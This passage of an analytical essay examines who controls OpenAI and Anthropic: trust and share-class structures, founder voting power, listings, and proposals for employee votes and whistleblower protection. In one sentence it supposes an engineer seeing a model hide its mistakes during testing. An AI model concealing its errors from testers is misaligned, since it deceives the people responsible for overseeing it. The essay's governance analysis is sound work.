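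Critics also noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried considers this less important than it looks, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and let it veto decisions that threaten safety. A clear rule on how directors must decide matters more than the wording of the mission statement, though the change is still a bad sign about OpenAI's priorities.

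### Could a stock market listing reopen the deal?

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), and the verdict in Musk's lawsuit removed a major obstacle to a stock market listing. The company filed confidentially for a listing the following month. By September, reports suggested it would list in 2027 or sooner.

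OpenAI could go public without weakening the foundation by selling ordinary shares and leaving the Class N shares unchanged. But buyers of the ordinary shares would have to accept a controlling owner they could never remove, with no kill switch like Anthropic's. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because it could not list at a reasonable valuation. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

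The company would need the foundation's written approval before giving investors a kill switch, and the directors who sit on both boards could grant it. The foundation would have to notify California at least 21 days beforehand. If the new terms broke a promise in the memorandum, the attorney general would also have to agree to change it. In 2025 Bonta and Jennings compromised on how much investors can earn but not on who controls the company, so a request to weaken that control would reopen the part of the deal they defended most strongly.

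California has its own financial reasons to compromise. According to the memorandum, OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. OpenAI has promised to keep its headquarters there, but that promise is subject to its directors' legal duties. OpenAI could seek looser terms by reminding the state how much it would lose if those duties seemed to require a move.

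## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

No single group controls Anthropic. Its seven founders can win almost any general shareholder vote, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors, and employees have a say in some disputes between the two. People who bought shares when the company listed in November 2026 can also vote, but their votes matter only when the founders disagree. This arrangement protects Anthropic's mission well from impatient investors, but much less well if the founders change their minds about it.

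### How the trustees got their majority

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", provided for in the documents for an early funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to choose a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework its legal form and have lawyers and governance scholars look for weaknesses in it. The committee became a purpose trust that holds Class T, a special class of stock with the right to elect directors.

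As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already let its directors weigh the public's interests, but nobody acting for the public could dismiss a director who ignored them. The trustees were supposed to fill that gap. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme risks rather than daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of rushing to release them first.

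The trustees' power grew in stages. At first they could elect one of five directors, according to Morley and colleagues, then two and eventually three as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years, by September 2027. Phasing in their power let the company correct mistakes in an untested design, but it also left founders and investors in charge while Anthropic grew into one of the world's most valuable companies.

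The trustees were slow to fill the board seats they were entitled to. Their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. They later added Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and on 14 April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. The trust reached that majority more than a year before the deadline.

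The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had still not filled the seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. That left the trust with three of the six remaining directors, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei and the two other directors the trustees had not chosen could have outvoted the trust's three. The vacancy did no harm unless the board split, but trustees who expected to need their majority would probably have filled the seat sooner.

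Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and by October 2026 only one of them was still a trustee: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. In August 2026 one trustee left for an executive post at Anthropic.

Lichtenberg lists three newer trustees alongside Shah. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth position was empty.

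### Five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range, and trading began the next day, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The company sold about 956 million new shares. The seven founders sold about 24 million of their own, worth roughly $2 billion.

The listing also brought in two new classes of stock, one for the founders and one for employees. Anthropic described all five classes in its October prospectus:

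| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but only 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
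| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect three directors and decide the other matters put to shareholders. The trust's single Class T share carries no votes there, but it elects the other four directors.

Drawing on the final November prospectus, Zinner (2026) adds in *Anthropic After the IPO* that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone other than the trustees can withhold that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, the same number as the founders. They would then need that party's cooperation to choose a majority of the board, which is what Anthropic created the trust to do.

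Investors also lost the right to fill a board seat when Anthropic went public. Anthropic had created that seat in 2023 so that investors' views would always reach the other directors, and Yasmin Razavi held it in October 2026. The general vote now fills every seat that the trust does not, so an investor can sit on the board only if the founders or the trustees agree.

The largest outside owners have no general vote. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N, according to Zinner. Google and six other technology companies, several of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock at the same time. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon's shares were converted this way, the buyers could vote them. Other Class A shareholders would then have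 a smaller share of the 49.9%, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

These partners can influence Anthropic through contracts instead. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing should also make the company less dependent on its partners for a while, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and about $71 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026.

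### How seven founders cast one vote

The company that holds the Class F share has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic often calls a co-founder, is not a member and has no say in how the share is voted, as Dina (2026) noted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

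A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, so four people can settle almost any general vote. If the founders cannot agree, their votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Suppose 70% of Class A votes support a proposal. If four founders oppose it, it loses, because the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote. If the founders are deadlocked, their votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes.

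Anthropic can issue as many new shares as it likes without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The founders can also give away nearly all their shares and keep control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This should make it easier for them to accept a loss for the sake of safety, since less of the money would be theirs. But it also means they could run the company badly and lose little money themselves, which is the worry Fried and Reiter raise about mission guardians.

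The founders' share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If three were left, two of them could decide how to vote it. According to Dina, the founders can also name ranked successors confidentially. Other shareholders may therefore not know who would inherit part of the company's most powerful vote.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That makes the choice of trustees more important over time, because they may one day have no comparably powerful group to answer to. For now, the founders have more power than the trustees in any matter that goes to shareholders. They could block a sale to a buyer with no interest in safety, even if every other shareholder wanted the money. They could also accept that buyer's offer over other shareholders' objections, but the board would normally have to approve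 the sale first, and the trust's directors could withhold approval.

### When do employees get a vote?

Non-founder employees hold Class E stock, which pays them nothing but lets them vote on a few matters. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic planned to use the stock for tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues (Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

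These accounts suggest that employees vote when the founders and the trustees disagree and neither can settle the matter alone, but they do not establish which disputes over directors go to a staff vote. The founders might be able to call a vote whenever they oppose one of the trust's directors, or only in narrower circumstances, such as a dispute over the seat with the additional approval requirement. It also matters whether the founders need a majority of all employees or only of those who vote. Until the terms are clearer, it is safer to treat Class E as a tie-breaker in some disputes than as a general right to dismiss the trust's directors.

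The vote still forces the trustees to consider what the staff would think. Without it, they could keep a director in place however strongly the founders objected.

### What if the trustees want a new chief executive?

The trustees cannot themselves dismiss a chief executive they believe is taking reckless risks. According to Popular AI, the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. If this means a direct veto, it is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, but the trustees can choose directors who will block such decisions.

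The first step would therefore be to persuade the board. If all four of the trust's directors agreed, they could replace the chief executive by four votes to three. If one of the four seats were empty, the vote could tie three to three and the motion would fail. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive had a tie-breaking vote except on matters involving a conflict of interest. Amodei could not have used it to save his own job, but a tie would have left him in office anyway.

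If some of their directors refused, the trustees could replace them. The prospectus gives the trustees this power "generally", so there may be exceptions. They would also have to find people willing to join a board during a fight with its founders. After Kreps left, the trustees took more than four months to fill an ordinary vacancy. At that pace, a dangerous model could be on sale for months before the new directors first met.

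The trustees would also need to learn of the danger in time. According to loops, they had a right to advance notice of steps such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch is neither, so trustees worried about one would depend on what their directors or the company told them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to defer to the board over a release.

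The conflict would continue after a successful vote, because the seven founders, possibly including the one just dismissed, would still control the general vote and three board seats. They could ask employees to help overrule the trust. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its staff could only threaten to leave, but Anthropic's staff may also be able to vote. The trust's directors would need a reason they could explain to employees quickly and a successor employees would accept.

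Even so, the trustees are in a stronger legal position than most critics of a chief executive. Ordinary shareholders at a founder-controlled company could do nothing in this situation, but the trustees can form a board majority without any founder's support, provided that they keep all four seats filled and nobody blocks their choice for the seat that requires extra approval.

### What if the founders want a director out?

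Suppose the founders want to remove one of the trust's directors who keeps voting to delay profitable models. Their 50.1% does not directly help them, because the general vote does not cover the trust's four seats.

The founders also should not be able to outvote the trust's directors by enlarging the board. The prospectus describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, so a larger board should come with more seats for the trust. Otherwise, the founders could add four seats and fill them with allies, leaving the trust's four directors a minority of 11. The founders also could not cancel the trust's stock on their own. Under the charter in force in September, converting it into ordinary stock required the consent of the trustees and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

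That leaves persuasion and the employee vote, and persuasion may often be enough. The founders run the company, control much of what the trustees hear about it and may have helped choose some of the trustees. If the founders told them that a director was disruptive, the trustees might quietly decline to support that director for another term.

If the trustees refused, the founders would need the employees' support. This is a real check, because the founders would have to make their case to thousands of people, many of whom understand the technology and some of whom joined because of the company's mission. But unlike the neutral board member in German coal and steel companies, Anthropic's employees work for one side in the dispute, and many own shares that would gain value from a faster launch.

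If the founders won the vote but the trustees could then appoint a replacement with the same views, the founders would gain only a delay. The employee vote is therefore much more powerful if it also limits whom the trustees can choose next.

### What if investors want to end the trust?

Anthropic let a large enough majority of shareholders override the trustees. It designed the required majority to rise as the trustees gained power, because the company would have learned more by then and the stakes would be higher.

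Under the older charter, changing the trust's powers after November 2024 took either 85% of the votes or the approval of the holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to a machine-written check on Longterm Wiki, a reference site. At least 75% of the board also had to agree, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on that charter. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two of the trust's four could have blocked a change. The commentary warned that these rules protected the trust only from changes to the charter. Shareholders might still be able to change the trust agreement, which is a separate document.

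By September 2026 the charter no longer gave shareholders any way to override the trust, and loops inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

It is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing. The summary of voting rights on the cover of the October prospectus does not mention it, but a summary could easily omit it. Mowshowitz's account of who can overrule the trust names the founders and employees but not investors. Stokel-Walker found only that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several parties. Anthropic may have kept the old rule alongside the employee vote or replaced it with that vote.

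If the rule did survive and counts all general votes, investors cannot use it alone. The founders' Class F share has 50.1% of those votes, so the most that everyone else could assemble is:

100% − 50.1% = 49.9%

That is 35.1 percentage points short of the 85% needed to end the trust, so a vote would fail even if every pension fund, bank and private shareholder supported it.

The founders, however, could end it with investors' help. They would start with 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of the Class A votes. They already have some of those, because the seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Before the listing, the main threat to the trustees was investors with enough votes, but now it would be founders who had fallen out with the trustees and could offer shareholders a more profitable company.

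The answer changes if the rule counts only Class A shares. The founders hold about 1.7 billion shares. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at 847 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. At least a third of that total is Class N shares belonging to Amazon, Google and the fund, which leaves about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders would own about 15% of those and everyone else about 85%, which is so close to the threshold that the result depends on how these figures are rounded.

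The founders' charitable pledges would weaken their position under this second way of counting. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would hold only about 3% of Class A and could no longer block the other shareholders unless the recipients voted with them. Some recipients might have to, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities.

Even then, investors would struggle to end the trust. If the rule requires 85% of all votes that exist, every unvoted share counts against ending it, and many small shareholders never vote. A dispute would have to make investors very angry before more than 85% of them voted and agreed.

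This weakens Fried's case for Anthropic's kill switch, which he expected to stop trustees from doing anything investors found intolerable. If investors need the founders, the trustees mainly have to avoid upsetting the founders. That constraint would still prevent a reckless campaign that everyone at the company opposed, but it would do little for trustees who thought the founders had become the danger.

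### Are the trustees independent and expert enough?

Critics of the trust have often objected first to its secrecy. In October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed. The voting agreement might commit the trustees to choose directors in a particular way. Later that month, Bilanz called the trust opaque.

Both complaints came before the prospectus, which partly answered them. It showed, for example, that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and that trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. But summaries are a poor substitute for the agreements themselves, because a lawyer in a dispute over a director would want to know exactly what the word "generally" allows.

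Trustees serve one-year terms, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of colleagues every year. If most trustees preferred to avoid trouble with the company, they could let an outspoken colleague's term expire without having to explain a dismissal. But short terms also let the trustees remove someone who has stopped paying attention. While one of the five positions is empty, the other four trustees can split two against two over whom to appoint.

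The trustee who moved to an executive post in August 2026 raises a harder doubt about independence. The ban on financial interests keeps trustees from profiting while they serve, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. The move does not show that this trustee's judgement was affected. Trustees often come from the same small professional circle as Anthropic's executives, and the company may have hired someone it had come to respect. A waiting period of about two years before trustees could take such jobs would remove most of the doubt.

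Anthropic chose the first trustees itself, which invites similar suspicion. The company had already said that its board picked them after a year-long search for people of character who understood AI's risks. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission, but he also thought it raised questions about the trustees' independence. The objection has weakened now that four of the original five have left, though the first trustees began the chain of appointments that led to the present ones.

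The criticism of the trustees' expertise has become stronger. The first group included Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The four trustees in October 2026 were distinguished in global health, national security, economics and physics, but none was best known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Defenders can reply that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that people who have run large institutions should be good at it. Bernanke led an organisation through a crisis in which private firms' risks fell on the public, which is close to the problem Anthropic described in 2023. Fontaine and Stubbs know about threats that software engineers might underestimate. A group of only AI researchers could also share too many of the founders' assumptions to question them.

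This reply is good but incomplete. The directors the trustees have chosen are also mostly business executives. When managers say that a model is safe, neither the trustees nor their directors may know enough to spot a weak argument. They could hire advisers, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong. The trustees could largely answer the criticism by giving their empty seat to a safety researcher with no ties to the company.

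The founders' power is the most serious of the critics' concerns because it affects what even excellent trustees could do. Anthropic created the trust on the theory that good intentions inside a company are not enough and that its directors should answer to someone without a stake in its success. Since the listing, the trustees have shared power with seven founders who each own about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. Defenders of founder control can say that it keeps the company with people who care about the mission, but the trust was meant to avoid relying on insiders' good intentions alone.

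In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and sensibly said it was not ready to offer the design as an example to others. Three years later, the company's public listing has changed the experiment before anyone could see how the original version worked under strain.

### What have the trustees changed so far?

The trustees have most clearly influenced who sits on the board, bringing in experienced outsiders who do not owe their seats to investors. These directors may have changed many decisions without the public knowing, since boards usually settle disagreements in private and a chief executive may drop a plan that the board would dislike. If the trustees openly prevailed over the founders in a disagreement, that would be much better evidence of their power.

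The best recent candidate for such evidence is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after trading began, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

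The decision shows some willingness to give up speed. Only a month earlier, Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. The loss of speed was limited, though, because smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

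Amodei's stated reasons for the delay leave unclear whether the trustees asked for it, supported it or heard about it afterwards, so the delay is weak evidence about the trust. It is better evidence for founder control, because a chief executive who could lose a shareholder vote might have hesitated to announce a delay less than two weeks after selling the public $81 billion of stock. But the founders chose this delay themselves, and the trust would matter most if the trustees wanted a longer one and the founders did not.

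## Would employee votes restrain an AI company?

Anthropic's employees can break some ties between its founders and its trust, which gives them more formal say than staff have at most American companies. Stronger voting rights could make employees a check on managers, since they often learn of dangers first and can stop work by leaving. But many of them are also large shareholders. Their votes would probably restrain managers most when stopping conduct they find immoral would lose them little money, and least when safety requires a halt that could halve the company's value.

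### What staff know and what they can withhold

The sociologist Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that outsiders cannot regulate AI the way they regulated cars. Officials could require seat belts because a car has a settled use. Developers keep changing what an AI system can do and what it is for, and they know about each change long before any regulator does. Ferreras therefore wants workers' ethical judgement to count whenever a company decides to make such a change.

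An engineer who tests a model may see it hide its mistakes months before a director reads a summary of the results, but may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for democratising AI companies, gives employees' often incomplete knowledge as one reason not to rely too heavily on them.

Staff also have leverage. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that departures can cripple a company that is short of skilled people. In 2023 OpenAI's board had full legal control, but employees defeated it by threatening to leave. Smaller groups are easier to fire. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

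This leverage may not last. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If that works, the company will need fewer researchers, and a walkout would hurt it less. Employees would still have a vote if it were written into the charter, although fewer of them would be left to cast it. Employees who want formal power therefore have good reason to bargain for it now.

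### Two majorities instead of one

Ferreras proposes a dual-majority board, also called economic bicameralism. Investors and workers would each elect a chamber of representatives. The two chambers would choose top managers together, and major strategic decisions would need a majority in both.

On a German supervisory board of 20, the chair can use a casting vote to approve a product that all ten worker members oppose. If the same 20 people were split into two chambers of ten, one of them for workers, and a product needed a majority in each, the workers could block it and no chair could overrule them. Five worker votes would be enough, since the other five would not be a majority.

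If major decisions need both chambers' approval, workers can block a model's release, but they can also block its withdrawal once it is on sale. Ferreras's design would also have given OpenAI's staff a formal say over replacing Sam Altman in 2023, and nearly all of them wanted him back. A company that adopted the design for safety would have to require majorities in both chambers to take a dangerous step, but in only one to stop it.

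Ferreras calls workers "labor investors" to distinguish them from capital investors. The distinction is clear at a car factory, but at an AI company the same person is often both.

### Seats on an ordinary board

Other reformers would put worker directors on the existing board. *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, a booklet by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work for an Oxford conference in June 2026, draws on a report that Ferreras and others wrote for the Spanish government. The committee would give workers a third of the seats at companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half at larger ones. A company could instead give its works council as much voting weight as the board. The plan covers all industries, and a company of Anthropic's size would have to give workers half the seats.

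The committee cites Germany's coal and steel model for these equal boards, which suggests that shareholders would not have the casting vote. It also wants worker directors to have ties to trade unions, so that they look beyond the interests of one company's staff. Those ties would help only if the union cared about the hazard.

A separate proposal would let works councils veto AI systems that affect how people work, from recruitment software to tools that monitor staff. The company would pay for an AI expert to advise the European-level council. The committee had ordinary employers in mind, but the veto could matter more at an AI developer. Read literally, the proposal would let staff stop managers from using a new model in the company's own research. A veto over public releases would not cover that use. However, staff might use the power mainly to protect their jobs, and it would give them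 no say over what the company sells to others.

American bills are more modest. Strine, Kovvali and Williams (2022) compare two from 2018 in *Lifting Labor's Voice*. Senator Tammy Baldwin's bill would require workers to elect a third of the directors at companies listed on a national exchange, with one vote per employee. Senator Elizabeth Warren's would set the share at 40% and cover companies with more than $1 billion in yearly receipts, listed or not. Either bill would give workers three seats on a board of seven.

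Workers with three of the seven seats could decide the outcome on a divided board, even without a majority. If a trust and the founders each had two allies among the other four directors, whichever side the workers joined would win. Minority seats might therefore matter more in an AI company with a split board than they have in most German firms.

Strine and colleagues doubt that Congress could simply copy other countries' worker board seats. Abroad, they write, codetermination "culminates, and does not begin, with board representation". Works councils train future worker directors and tell them about conditions in the workplace, and unions support both the councils and the directors. Without that support, a worker director at an American AI company might depend on the same management reports as the other directors. Strine and colleagues would start by turning the board's pay committee into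 a workforce committee that could set up works councils.

### When staff are also shareholders

The main objection to all these plans is that AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. According to *Amoral Drift*, salaried workers usually prefer a stable company because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs, while a successful one mostly enriches shareholders. Shares reverse this preference by giving employees a large part of the gains. Staff with shares are among the people the chapter calls "superstakeholders".

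Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of equity when it listed, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is about $44 million each, but early employees' larger holdings raise the average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. The typical employee may therefore have around $10 million.

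The illustration below uses that figure, along with invented numbers for pay and the added risk of losing a job. It assumes that losing a job costs one year's pay.

| If the company's value halves | AI researcher | German factory worker |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $400,000 | €50,000 |
| Shares in the company before the fall | $10 million | None |
| Loss on shares | $5 million | None |
| Expected loss from a 10-point higher risk of losing the job | $40,000 | €5,000 |
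| Total expected loss, in years of pay | 12.6 | 0.1 |

The researcher's loss, as a share of pay, is about 126 times the factory worker's. The behavior of worker directors in Germany is therefore a poor guide to how an AI company's staff would vote.

Suppose instead that a six-month delay costs a $1 trillion company $3 billion, and its value falls by the same amount. That 0.3% fall would cost the researcher $30,000, or less than a month's pay. Many people would accept that loss to prevent a serious accident. The conflict becomes severe when a halt might cause the company to lose its lead, because investors would then mark down years of expected profit.

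Wealth could also make some employees braver. Someone with $10 million can afford to resign, and may care less about the second $5 million than the first. Newer staff may worry more about a fall in the share price. Cameron reports that Anthropic employees' options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. At the offer price of $83, such an option is worth about $80. If the share price halved, it would still be worth almost $39, while an option to buy at $83 would be worth nothing.

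Selling shares weakens the conflict, but only gradually. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A researcher with $10 million in shares who did so would still hold $9 million. OpenAI has bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界. Earlier sales came to $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2024.

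Some employees would rather wait to sell. According to the same report, a sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, possibly because staff expected a better price after the listing. OpenAI's August buyback valued the company at $852 billion. By November, investors were reportedly valuing it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Employees who sold in August missed a large gain, which gives their colleagues a reason to wait.

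### What have AI staff done when values and business conflicted?

AI workers have often objected to their employers' decisions, and sometimes at real cost to themselves. Their record of changing those decisions is mixed.

| Date | What staff did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025 |
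| May 2024 | About 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts | Google kept them |
| June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter | California wrote one of its demands into law in 2025 |
| April 2025 | 12 former OpenAI employees filed a court brief against its restructuring | OpenAI agreed the next month to keep nonprofit control, under pressure from two attorneys general |
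| April 2025 | About 300 DeepMind employees in London were reported to be seeking to join a union, partly over military work | Google did not restore its promise on weapons |
| February 2026 | More than 300 Google and 60 OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract, then added limits on surveillance after criticism |

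Employees' clearest victory was at Google, over Project Maven, but it lasted less than seven years. They had won a promise that managers could withdraw. If staff had held a veto over military contracts, the company would have needed their consent to change course. The 2026 letter is also encouraging, because employees supported a competitor against their own companies' financial interests. But one government contract is a small part of what Google or OpenAI is worth, so signing put little of anyone's savings at risk.

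The Right to Warn signatories wanted an anonymous way to report dangers to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to stop punishing critics by withholding pay they had already earned. Ferreras quotes their view that staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". The signatories had worked under a foundation or trust themselves, and did not believe that such "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives.

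Eleven of the 13 signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. Seven months earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter supporting Altman. Signing a letter that most of the office supports is much less risky than criticising an employer in public, so the difference in numbers doesn't prove that few staff worried about safety.

OpenAI had also given departing employees a strong reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, those who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the terms and let former staff keep their shares. Some employees will risk a lot of money on principle, as Kokotajlo was prepared to, but a company can't count on a majority doing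 so in a vote.

Resignations have exposed problems more often than they have solved them. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded his team. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon contract, which stayed in force. Employees who resign on principle also give up their votes, so the remaining voters are slightly less likely to object.

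### What American law allows

An American company can give its staff votes without waiting for Congress, as Anthropic did with its Class E stock. It could, for example, issue each employee a special voting share and cancel it when the employee leaves.

When the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, it gave employees a class of stock with ten votes per share. The Collective Intelligence Project expects this to put employees in control of the board over time. Votes still depend on shares, so an executive with a million shares would have as many votes as 1,000 technicians with 1,000 shares each. One vote per person would give much less weight to the employees with the most money at stake.

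An employee share class is easier to create before or during a listing than after, because Nasdaq's rules generally stop a listed company from issuing new stock that takes voting power away from existing shareholders. Anthropic created its employee class as part of its listing. OpenAI could create one before it lists, but it would probably need the OpenAI Foundation's consent if the new shares voted on directors.

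The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is an obstacle to works councils because it forbids employers to dominate or finance a body that represents employees in dealings over pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. A German-style works council created by the company would probably break this rule. A staff committee that dealt only with the safety of the company's models might not, but it would have to avoid subjects such as workloads, even if overwork was causing the safety problem.

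Staff could also form an independent union. The employer would then have to bargain over pay and conditions, but generally not over which products to sell. Supervisors, who would include many of the people running research teams, have no protected right to join.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers more directly. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees can also report violations of the Act, and they can go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who have the power to investigate.

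SB 53 has three important limits:

- It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who discovers that a customer is misusing a model must rely on weaker, general laws.
- It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.
- Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, but need to pass reports to their directors only once a quarter. A warning filed in the week of a launch could reach the board almost three months later.

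Anthropic's listing gave its staff some extra protection, because federal law also covers employees of public companies who report that investors are being misled. An engineer who knows the company has exaggerated a model's safety to shareholders may now have two laws to rely on, though neither gives the engineer any power over the model's release. Ferreras thinks whistleblower protection is inadequate because companies can offer generous departure packages in return for silence.

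### Could better rules make a staff vote work?

Secret ballots would be the easiest improvement. German works councils are already elected this way, and secrecy would protect employees from the pressure to conform that some OpenAI staff felt in 2023. But it would also let people vote to protect their savings without admitting it. Secret ballots would work better for electing representatives than for deciding on a particular model, because voters might need to see the details of an unfixed security flaw, which a company can't safely show to 5,000 people.

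Reserving seats for safety staff would bring in people who understand the evidence, and SB 53 offers a rough definition of who should vote. But managers decide who works on safety, so they could move critics to other teams before an election or dissolve a troublesome team. The charter could let anyone who had worked on safety in the past two years keep their vote, but most of these voters would still own shares.

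Representatives could be required to sell their shares when they take office and accept a fixed salary. This would remove their own conflict of interest without making them poor. Their voters would still have a conflict, so a representative who supported an expensive halt might lose the next election. Limiting representatives to a single long term would help, but it would also make them less answerable to the staff who chose them.

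Another approach is to change what everyone is paid. *Amoral Drift* suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals over about three years, and fewer if it doesn't. The amounts would have to be very large. Suppose an employee is due 100 shares worth $100 each, and a safety halt halves the price but earns a 20% bonus:

without the halt: 100 × $100 = $10,000

with the halt and the bonus: 120 × $50 = $6,000

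The employee still loses 40%, and would need twice as many shares to break even. *Amoral Drift* also points out that safety is hard to measure, that some dangers appear only after the shares have been paid out, and that a board under commercial pressure might set easy targets. It suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust.

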